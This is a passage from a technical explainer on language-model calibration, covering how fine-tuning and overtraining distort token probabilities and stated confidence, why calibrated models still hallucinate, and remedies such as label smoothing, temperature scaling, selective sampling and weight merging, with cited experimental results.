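The same models show that sharper probabilities needn't bring more falsehoods. OpenAI measured how evenly each model divided its probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she". The average entropy was 0.735 bits for GPT-3, 0.503 for the 16-epoch SFT model and 0.737 for InstructGPT. These correspond roughly to splits of 79/21, 89/11 and 79/21. The SFT model was the most sharply decided of the three and, at least in closed-domain tasks, fabricated the least. (Neither sentence is the right one, so these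 figures don't measure calibration.)

OpenAI didn't publish truthfulness results for SFT models trained for different numbers of epochs, so we don't know whether a one-epoch model's fabrication rate would have been above or below 8%.

### Why calibrated models still say false things

Preserving calibration wouldn't be enough to make a model truthful. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, even if its training data contains no errors, a calibrated base model must state falsehoods at a certain rate about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays.

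Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 statements of birthdays, of which 200 are about people who appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people who are not in the training data. A calibrated model must match this rate, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates will also be for people not in the data. Nearly all of these will be wrong, because the model has no information about the dates. In general, the rate of falsehoods is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once, minus the model's miscalibration.

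The theorem's lower bound on the rate of false statements falls as miscalibration rises, so a model can make fewer false statements by becoming a worse predictor of text. A model that only repeated the 800 statements about people it had seen more than once would state no false birthdays, but it would give unfamiliar people far too little probability. Fine-tuning that makes a model avoid obscure subjects could therefore make it more truthful but less calibrated in this sense. However, the theorem concerns text that a model generates freely. When a user asks a question, a model can avoid a falsehood by answering "I don't know" without becoming worse at estimating which answers are likely.

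*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues (2025), asks why models don't do this more often. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise its answer: most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing pays even at 1%. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing then earns

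$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Benchmark scoring could link overtraining to dishonesty even if extra epochs did not change a model's knowledge. A developer who chooses checkpoints by accuracy will favour one that always guesses over one that sometimes answers "I don't know". In the reasoning experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, for example, the 16-epoch model scored much higher than the one-epoch model on GPQA. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored lower (−147 against −34).

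### Does stated confidence survive post-training?

Post-training distorts token probabilities, but this would matter less if the stated confidence that users see remained reliable. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in instruct models, confidence stated in words or numbers was better calibrated than token probability.

More recently, the six instruct models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU showed the reverse. The table compares the ECE of their token probabilities, from the previous section, with the ECE of their stated confidence, which they gave either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" that the researchers converted to numbers.

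| Model | Token probability | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.167 | 0.513 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.109 | 0.414 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.421 | 0.713 | 0.548 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.245 | 0.677 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.220 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

Stated confidence did worse in every model, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers asked each model about all four options, including those it would never have chosen, while the token figures seem to cover only the chosen answers. A model that gave 90% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.65 in this test, because only one option in four is right. If the researchers had asked only about the answers it chose, and 73% of those were right, its ECE would have been 0.17. The result therefore doesn't overturn Tian and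 colleagues' finding about a model's own answers.

It does show that stated confidence can be incoherent. The four options exclude one another, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. Base models also did poorly when asked to express confidence as a phrase, with an average ECE of 0.34, so post-training worsened an ability that was already weak.

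How a model expresses confidence probably depends on which expressions of confidence its training examples contain and its raters reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are right, and a suggestion that models copy the way people express certainty. At OpenAI, by contrast, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer.

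By the same reasoning, extra epochs on examples that never express doubt should make a model express doubt less often. If the examples express doubt where it is warranted, more epochs might help the model do the same (a later section covers such training). The studies that tracked calibration across epochs measured token probabilities or sampled answers, so they can't show whether either effect occurs. Asking each checkpoint how sure it is of the answers it has just given would be a simple test.

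## Must better samples cost truthful probabilities?

Better samples require somewhat less truthful probabilities, because no single distribution can both match the full variety of what people write and produce only the best of it. For long answers, though, this unavoidable conflict adds very little log loss, far less than overtrained models actually incur. The rest of the added loss comes from current training methods and from using the same probabilities to write text and to express confidence.

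### What log loss and readers penalise

Let P be the distribution of text that people write and Q the distribution of text that a model writes. As the proof for log loss showed, the model's loss is the entropy of P plus the KL divergence from P to Q. This is the forward KL divergence. Swapping P and Q gives the reverse KL divergence:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

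Forward KL averages over human texts, so it grows without limit as the model's probability for something people write approaches zero. Reverse KL averages over the model's own texts, so it is high when the model writes things that people almost never write. It penalizes omissions only lightly. If a model never produces a kind of text that makes up 1% of human writing, but produces everything else in the right proportions, its reverse KL is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, while its forward KL is infinite. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves a related rule for distributions made up of separate clusters, or modes. If a model produces only one mode, its reverse KL is the negative logarithm of that mode's share.

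As a small example with two modes, suppose 60% of letters are formal throughout and 38% are casual throughout. Another 1% open formally and close casually, and 1% do the reverse. A limited model chooses the opening and the closing independently, so it can't make them match. The table shows which version of this model scores best under each divergence. It also includes a writer who is always formal.

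| Writer | Formal | Casual | Mixed | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reader's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Model with lowest forward KL | 37% | 15% | 48% | 0.57 | 1.19 | 2.53 |
| Model with lowest reverse KL | 96% | 0.04% | 4% | 2.35 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Always formal | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising forward KL gives a model that covers both styles but writes nearly half its letters badly, whereas minimising reverse KL gives one that almost always writes a good formal letter and rarely uses the casual style. However, *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that a single bell curve fitted to a mixture of two by minimising reverse KL can still spread over both instead of settling on one.

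The last column comes from an argument in Huszár's *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) about people who judge samples one at a time. It assumes that readers dislike surprising text and that their expectations match what people really write. Their average surprise is then the average of −log P(x) over the model's texts, which equals reverse KL plus the entropy of Q. A model minimises this surprise by always writing the most probable letter. Huszár therefore subtracts the entropy to reward variety, leaving reverse KL.

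Both divergences are zero when the model matches people exactly, so a model that could remember how its letter began would have no reason to choose between them. But the reader's surprise is lower for the always-formal writer (0.51) than for people themselves (0.77). Raters who see one sample at a time can therefore prefer a distorted model to a perfect one. As Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, one bad output can leave a lasting impression, while users may never notice a text that the model can't produce. (Surprise is only a rough stand-in for quality, since readers can also enjoy text that is unusually good.)

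A model can have a log loss close to that of an excellent model even if most of its samples are bad. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) consider a model that produces noise 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an excellent model. It still gives every real example at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its loss is higher by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. They were writing about images, but the arithmetic also holds for text. Over a 500-token answer, the increase is less than 0.01 nats per token, even though 99 of every 100 answers the model produces are noise.

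### How small errors accumulate

A language model's errors can also compound as it generates text. In training it continues human text, but in generation it continues its own, and an odd word can put it in a situation unlike anything in its training data. Its next predictions are then worse, which makes further odd words more likely.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. A model writes perfectly, except that at each word it has a 1-in-T chance of switching permanently to random words, where T is the length of the text. With T at 1,000, this flaw adds only about 0.001 nats per word to the model's log loss, but 63% of its texts turn into gibberish by the end.

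To detect such drift, they compared a model's entropy over its own generations with its log loss on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[-\log Q(y)\big]}_{\text{entropy over its own text}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[-\log Q(y)\big]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}$$

GPT-2 failed this test badly. Its perplexity on human text was 23.7, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 24 equally likely words. When it continued its own text, the equivalent figure rose to 61.2. The figure also rose for the three other models that Braverman and colleagues tested.

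The hyperfitting experiments instead compared entropy and log loss only on human text. On that test, the base Llama 3.1 8B was slightly overconfident. A model can pass this test and still become far too uncertain when it continues text it generated itself.

Entropy calibration is also a weak requirement because it constrains only averages. A model could meet it while being overconfident about medicine and underconfident about which adjective comes next.

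### Larger models drift almost as much

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether the problem disappears as models grow. They tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model received 128 tokens of a text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The texts were Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 of each.

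Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the texts went on, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of model size by fitting a power law, in which the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to size raised to some exponent. They found exponents of around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so a model with 144 times as many parameters (the range from the smallest Qwen2.5 to the largest) would have a gap about 22% smaller on prose and 77% smaller on code. The newer families improved somewhat faster with size than the older ones.

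Their explanation starts from rare words. Suppose a model derails whenever it generates something that it saw only once in training. By the Good–Turing estimate, which also gave the rate of invented birthdays in the previous section, the chance of this at each step is about the share of the training data made up of items that occur once. If the item ranked i in frequency has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, then after m training examples this share is proportional to

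$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

Prose has an α close to 1, which gives an exponent near zero because a larger dataset keeps bringing in new rare items. Code has an α of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured one. The match is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets and a model that draws words independently. Cao and colleagues call for tests on more datasets.

### Why the usual remedies raise log loss

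If base models are too uncertain when they continue their own text, sharpening their predictions should help, and it does up to a point. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, passages with too much entropy were incoherent, while those with too little looped or copied the training data. One low-entropy passage from a Qwen model was a long numbered list of tropical storms.

Some of the sharpening from fine-tuning may therefore correct a fault in the base model, but sharpening also raises log loss on human text. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 towards 0.8, entropy fell and log loss rose. The temperature at which entropy equalled log loss was similar for small and large models, which may explain why developers still restrict sampling from large models about as much as from small ones.

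Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the largest instruct models overshot, ending with less entropy than their log loss warranted. Llama 3 was an exception in that its calibration error appeared to grow after instruction tuning, though Cao and colleagues suspect that their software tokenized its text incorrectly. Part of the rise in log loss may also reflect a change of task, because instruct models are trained to answer users rather than to continue Wikipedia articles. The experiments didn't vary the number of epochs, so they don't show how much of the overshoot comes from overtraining.

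Both remedies sharpen the model's predictions after human text as well as after its own mistakes. Log loss depends only on the predictions after human text, where the base model was roughly calibrated, so sharpening them makes log loss worse.

### Calibration without a higher log loss

A more precise remedy exists in theory. Braverman and colleagues proposed changing the temperature of whole texts instead of single tokens. Raise the probability of every possible text to the power 1 + α and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1. The log loss of the adjusted model is

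$$L(\alpha) = -(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\log Q(y)] + \log Z(\alpha)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q_\alpha}[\log Q(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\log Q(y)]$$

where Q_α is the adjusted model. At the α with the lowest log loss, the slope is zero, so the original model gives human texts and the adjusted model's texts the same average log probability. Substituting this into the first formula turns L into the entropy of Q_α, so the adjusted model is entropy calibrated. Its log loss can't be higher than before, because α = 0 gives back the original model.

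Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for sharpening the probabilities of whole texts, as Karan and Du (2025) show in *Reasoning with Sampling*. In an example similar to theirs, a model opens with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones, so each complete text that starts with B has a probability of 20%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, which raises A's share from 40% to 57%. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the first token, which gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. A's share then falls to 31%, even though A leads to the most probable text.

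Token-level temperature goes wrong here because it ignores how uncertain the model will be after each choice. Cao and colleagues correct for that with the future entropy, H, which is the model's total remaining entropy if it chooses a given token. Their adjusted probability for token y_t is

$$Q_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\big\{(1+\alpha_t)\log Q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t\,H(\text{rest} \mid y_{\le t})\big\}$$

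When α_t is positive, the first term sharpens the prediction, and the second makes a token less likely if the model would be uncertain about what follows it. In the example, A has a future entropy of 0 and B has log 3. With α_t = 1, B's weight becomes 0.36 ÷ 3 = 0.12 and A's stays at 0.16. These are exactly the weights we got by squaring the probabilities of whole texts, though in general the formula only approximates that adjustment.

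Computing H exactly would mean examining every continuation, so Cao and colleagues assume that an efficient algorithm can learn to predict it. More precisely, the algorithm has to produce predictors whose average error on new examples from the same source is at most some small δ. The procedure works backwards from the last token. It picks the α for that position that minimises log loss, samples continuations to train predictors of the remaining entropy, moves one position back and repeats. If the fitting of each α stops when the slope of the log loss is at most ε, then for texts of T tokens they prove that

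$$\big|\text{entropy} - \text{log loss}\big| \le 2T\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon$$

and that the adjusted model's log loss is no higher than the original's. The trade-off seen with temperature and instruction tuning is therefore not a law of language modelling, provided that the assumption holds.

The assumption is reasonable in principle but hard to satisfy. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats per token, δ must be at most 0.05 nats. Early in a 1,000-token text, the quantity to be predicted could be 2,000 nats, so the error would have to be at most one part in 40,000. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token, each trained on repeatedly sampled continuations. For 1,000 positions and 100,000 tokens, that is 100 million predictors. Cao and colleagues say the procedure is impractical.

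Approximations that take less compute give weaker guarantees. Braverman and colleagues looked only one token ahead, and this lowered the perplexity of text generated by an older recurrent network by almost 20 points. The full procedure would stop generations from drifting without making the model a worse predictor, but it wouldn't make the model write only excellent text or give it the right confidence in its facts.

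### Changing only the sampler

The simplest way to avoid this tradeoff is to leave the model unchanged and make the sampler, the program that picks tokens using the model's probabilities, more selective. Developers can still use the original probabilities whenever they need an estimate of uncertainty. On the question where answer A is right 70% of the time, the sampler can always write A while the system still records a confidence of 70%.

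Meister and colleagues describe temperature, top-p and similar methods as trading recall (the share of human text that the model can still produce) for precision (the share of its output that is good). Top-p sampling gives many tokens a probability of zero, so the sampler's output distribution could have infinite log loss if scored as a forecast. This is harmless unless someone uses that distribution as a forecast. The setting is also reversible, so a developer can sample selectively to write an answer, then sample the same model at temperature 1 to estimate its semantic confidence.

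Selective sampling can greatly improve answers. Karan and Du approximately sampled whole texts in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power, by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and usually keeping the more probable version. This raised the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, without any training, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The method generated about nine times as many tokens, though *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version that runs more than ten times faster.

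The gains probably don't depend on reaching that exact distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers fail to reach it with realistic amounts of computation. Simply generating several answers and keeping the most probable did about as well. These are their MATH500 results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Sampling method | Base model | Instruct model |
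|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% |
| Best of several, by average token log probability | 67.2% | 77.0% |
| Best of several, with regular culling of weak drafts | 70.0% | 76.9% |
| Power sampling (Power-SMC) | 70.6% | 76.9% |

The best sampler closed 93% of the gap between the base model and the instruct model with plain sampling. The instruct model gained under four points from selective sampling, presumably because its post-training had already sharpened its predictions. On GPQA's science questions, the gap was much smaller, and sampling closed only about half of it.

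Selective sampling also compares well with overtraining. In the hyperfitting experiments, top-p sampling alone gave the base Llama 3.1 8B most or all of the improvement in human ratings that hyperfitting did.

### What a sampler can't copy

A sampler can only select from texts that the model already makes reasonably likely. If a base model answers a kind of request properly once in 1,000 attempts, drawing 16 samples will produce at least one proper answer only 1.6% of the time. A few epochs of fine-tuning could make proper answers the usual result.

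Sharpening also favours probable text, which isn't always good text. The matched-entropy experiment showed that temperature can't reproduce the way hyperfitting reorders the next tokens. Sharpening whole texts can change which next token ranks highest, but it favours short texts, because each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1. When Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned the base model to match the sharpened distribution closely, it collapsed into answers that were far too short. The cruder samplers avoided this because they never got close to the sharpened distribution.

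A separate reward model could rank the samples by quality instead of probability, which would leave the original probabilities intact. But some of the samples must still be good, and generating them takes computation on every request, while fine-tuning is done only once.

Separating the sampler from the model also does not make an answer honest by itself, because some mechanism still has to put the recorded 70% into the reply.

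### The size of the unavoidable cost

The arithmetic that Theis and colleagues applied to noise also applies to good text. Suppose a model writes the best possible text 99% of the time and behaves like the original model the other 1%. However narrow the range of "best" text is, the new model's log loss on any human answer is at most 4.61 nats higher in total than the original's, or about 0.009 nats per token for a 500-token answer.

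In the *Instruct-SkillMix* experiment, held-out loss rose by 1.01 nats per token between epoch 2 and epoch 11, more than 100 times as much. Wanting mostly excellent samples can't explain such a large increase. The more likely cause is repeated training on one reference answer per prompt. However, the mixture shows only that a better distribution exists, and nobody has a training method that reliably finds it.

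The calculation is less reassuring for short answers, where the 4.61 nats can't be spread over hundreds of tokens. Suppose the answer to the 70/30 question is one token long, and the model answers A 99% of the time and samples from the 70/30 distribution the other 1%. B's probability then falls from 30% to 0.3%, and the expected log loss rises from 0.61 to 1.75. Better samples and truthful probabilities do conflict here, because a single distribution over "A" and "B" can't both produce the more likely answer every time and show how often that answer is right.

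Better samples and truthful probabilities conflict only if the same distribution has to provide both. A model can avoid the conflict by stating its confidence in words, for example by always replying "probably A, about 70%". Alternatively, a developer could use an overtrained checkpoint to write the answer and the checkpoint from the likelihood optimum to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Developers who save checkpoints during fine-tuning already have both models, though the second would have to evaluate answers that it might not have written.

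## Which training and repair methods keep both?

Several methods recover much of a model's calibration while barely changing its accuracy. Label smoothing works during SFT, and rewarding accurate confidence works during reinforcement learning. Fitting a temperature after SFT is the repair that takes the least compute. There is less evidence that the answers stay as pleasant to read, because most experiments scored exam questions, not prose. None compared models trained for different numbers of epochs.

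### Label smoothing during fine-tuning

Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of every token in the example answer towards 1. Label smoothing aims slightly lower. With K tokens in the vocabulary and a smoothing rate β, the target for token k is

$$(1-\beta)\,y_k + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where y_k is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. The gradient on each logit becomes the model's probability minus this target. With β at 0.1, training therefore stops raising the example's token once its probability reaches about 90%, and the logits no longer grow without limit.

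Huang, Lu and Zeng, whose explanation of miscalibration after instruction tuning came up earlier, also tested this remedy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at β = 0.1. These are the results on MMLU:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, plain | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
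| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
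| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Average ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.044, and no model lost more than 0.8 points of accuracy. ECE also fell in every comparison on two other benchmarks.

It is less clear why smoothing works so well. It spreads the missing 10% over the whole vocabulary, so with 128,000 tokens each wrong answer letter has a target below one in a million. If an evaluator rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 1, a model that matched its smoothed targets perfectly would still give the correct letter a probability above 99.999%. The 90% ceiling therefore can't explain the low ECE in such a test. Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing counteracts the loss of variety in a model's internal features, which they blame for miscalibration after instruction tuning, but they rely on theorems and findings from other papers.

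Smoothing helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models much less than the 8-billion one. Huang and colleagues prove that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probabilities as sharply, which leaves less overconfidence to correct. Gemma 2 2B is an exception, since it benefited most despite having an even larger vocabulary. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a cap on Gemma's logits, but a cap should limit confidence, not increase it.

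The method used to take a lot of memory because the loss depends on the logit of every token. In one benchmark with 8,192 tokens, a standard implementation used 28 gigabytes to compute the loss and its gradients, while code by Huang and colleagues used 1.2 gigabytes and ran faster.

Label smoothing can also badly damage a model. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, used it to fine-tune four chat models on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by an average of about 14 points across five general benchmarks. When they trained on one trivia set and tested on another, the ECE of the models' semantic confidence ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. An ECE of 1 means a model was completely certain and always wrong, so training must have collapsed. A developer should check for such a collapse before relying on the results in the table.

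### Temperature scaling after training

Temperature scaling leaves the model as it is and divides its logits z by a single number τ:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The developer chooses the τ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking of the options doesn't change.

Checkpoint C from the earlier example was 99% confident on the half of the questions where it was right 90% of the time, and 70% confident on the half where it was right 50% of the time. If every question has two options, the best temperature is about 2.27. This lowers the two confidences to 88% and 59%, and log loss falls from 0.625 to 0.518, close to the 0.509 of the perfectly calibrated Checkpoint A. A small error remains because no single temperature can lower 99% to 90% and 70% to 50%.

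The fitted temperature should apply only when the system reports its confidence. Sampling text at 2.27 would make the writing incoherent.

Temperature scaling can't restore information the model has lost or undo a change in how tokens rank, such as the one hyperfitting causes.

A single temperature may also fail to calibrate a model across subjects. Suppose a model is 95% confident on two-option questions about both geography and law, but is right 80% of the time on geography and 60% on law. Matching its confidence to its accuracy would take a temperature of 2.1 for geography and 7.3 for law. With the geography setting, the model would still be 80% confident on law.

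How well a temperature fitted on one task works on another depends on how different the tasks are. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 worked on three sets of questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fitted temperatures for four chat models on a mixture of three multiple-choice exams, and ECE also fell on a fourth exam. But when Jin and colleagues fitted temperatures on Alpaca's general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice exams, ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251 for a Llama model and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna, though it fell for the other two models. Fitting the temperature on the same kind of exam as the test brought all four below 0.06. Most tokens in Alpaca's answers are phrasing, so a temperature that suits them may not suit the answer letters in a multiple-choice exam.

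### Further training on questions with known answers

If adjusting the temperature isn't enough, a developer can train the finished chat model a little further. Xiao and colleagues did this with four models that had already been through RLHF or DPO. They trained on 3,000 questions from the three exams for five epochs, with log loss on the answer letter alone, and call the method calibration-aware fine-tuning.

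| Model | ECE, same exams: before | Temperature | Further training | ECE, new exam: before | Temperature | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

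Accuracy rose by one to four points on the same exams and by two to nine on the new one. Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each retrained model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's. It chose the retrained model's answers 52%, 46%, 62% and 47% of the time, so on average the writing was no worse. This is some of the best evidence that a repair can keep both, although the confidence scores cover only answer letters.

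A second version also trains on the text of the questions and penalises miscalibration directly:

$$\text{loss} = \text{SFT loss} + \lambda\,\big\|\,p(x) - \text{conf}(x)\,\big\|^2$$

Here conf(x) is the model's set of probabilities for the options, and p(x) is an estimate of what they should be. The algorithm estimates p(x) by sorting the training questions into bins by confidence and using the accuracy in each bin as the target for the preferred option. It then trains the model towards the targets and sorts the questions again. Accuracy on the same exams rose by 16 to 23 points, but on the new exam it was about the same as with the simpler version, and ECE was higher. When Xiao and colleagues trained with the penalty alone, the model guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no ECE.

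They explain the higher ECE with a theory of two regimes. Below a critical accuracy, a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and above it some miscalibration is unavoidable. The second regime can't be a hard limit on top-answer ECE, because a developer could always give every preferred answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, as in Checkpoint B. This removes the ECE without changing any answers. The second regime may still describe where a particular training run tends to end up.

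The simple version's good results also depend on the training recipe. Jin's team, which includes four of the original researchers, applied the simple version to the same four models with 2,000 exam questions and got an ECE of about 0.24 on each. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, more than in the first study. Stronger training could explain both the change in ECE and the larger accuracy gain, in which case the repair itself overtrained the models.

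Jin and colleagues propose a bilevel method, meaning that one optimisation runs inside another. It gives every token its own temperature τ and shift l:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau_i + l_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau_j + l_j}}$$

The inner optimisation trains the model to minimise log loss with these adjustments. The outer optimisation chooses the adjustments that give the highest entropy on held-out questions. Solving this exactly would take far too much computation, so at each iteration the algorithm takes a few trial training steps to estimate how much lower the training loss could go, and penalises that difference.

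With training on Alpaca and testing on exams, the results were:

| Model | ECE, before | ECE, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Mistral's calibration improved most, but its accuracy fell by eight points. The Llama model also lost almost six points on average across the five general benchmarks. Results for these two models varied considerably between random seeds. For written answers on a trivia dataset the models hadn't trained on, the average ECE of semantic confidence fell from 0.085 to 0.067.

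Raising entropy helps only while a model is overconfident, and the objective does not show when the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Temperature scaling works better when the developer has labelled questions from the right subject. In that setting, it gave the Llama model an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.175 for the bilevel method.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Another repair needs no training at all. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged the weights θ of base and instruct models. In its simplest form, the merged model is

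$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

The merges mainly interpolate along an arc instead of a straight line. On GPQA's science questions, the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5%, and the instruct version scored 29.1% with an ECE of 0.320. A merge with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0% with an ECE of 0.065.

This result is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best λ after seeing the scores. They recommend λ = 0.5 as a default. As the base model's share rose, the merged models also lost some of the benefits of the instruct model's training. They followed explicit instructions less well and produced more toxic text.

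Hu and colleagues didn't test overtrained models, but a developer who saves checkpoints could merge the one from the likelihood optimum with a later one. Both checkpoints would already follow instructions, so the loss might be smaller.

### Teaching a model to match a distribution

The debate about mode collapse began with a model that kept answering 97 when asked for a random number. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to handle such requests better. Each training prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. They call the method Calibration Fine-Tuning, but it is unrelated to Xiao and colleagues' method. "Calibration" here means matching a requested distribution, not knowing how likely an answer is to be right.

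One version of the training gives the model the exact target probability of every next token. Suppose the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and each digit is one token. Four of the twelve numbers start with 1, so the first token should be "1" with probability 4/12 and each digit from 2 to 9 with probability 1/12. After a "1", the model has four options, which are to stop or to write 0, 1 or 2, and each should have probability 1/4. The other version draws many random answers for each prompt and trains on them with ordinary log loss.

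Both versions worked about equally well. On 12 kinds of distribution that the models hadn't trained on, the gap between their samples and the target typically shrank by a factor of two to four. The models also improved on open requests such as naming a city. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B the same question 100 times, training with exact targets raised the share of distinct answers from 11% to 49%. On NoveltyBench, which scores answers on both quality and variety, 8 of the 12 models improved.

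The training caused most models to lose some general ability. A combined score on five short benchmarks fell for 9 of the 12 models under each version, with the clearest losses in grade-school arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers discourages models from reasoning at length. GPT-OSS-20B's answers became more varied but less useful, and its NoveltyBench score fell from 3.8 to 2.2. But perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for at least 10 of the 12 models.

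Ordinary log loss worked here, which supports the earlier explanation that models become too certain by memorising one reference answer per prompt. In this experiment, each prompt came with many different answers, and the model learned their distribution. Developers could likewise collect more than one answer for each request that has several good ones. This might preserve variety, though it wouldn't train a model to identify facts it hasn't learned.

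### Training stated confidence

One way around the conflict between good answers and truthful probabilities is for the model to write its best answer and say how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to train a language model to state its confidence in its own answers. They gave GPT-3 about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, measured its accuracy on each type of question, and trained it to state that figure as its confidence. If GPT-3 got 21% of one type right, the label for every answer of that type was 21%.

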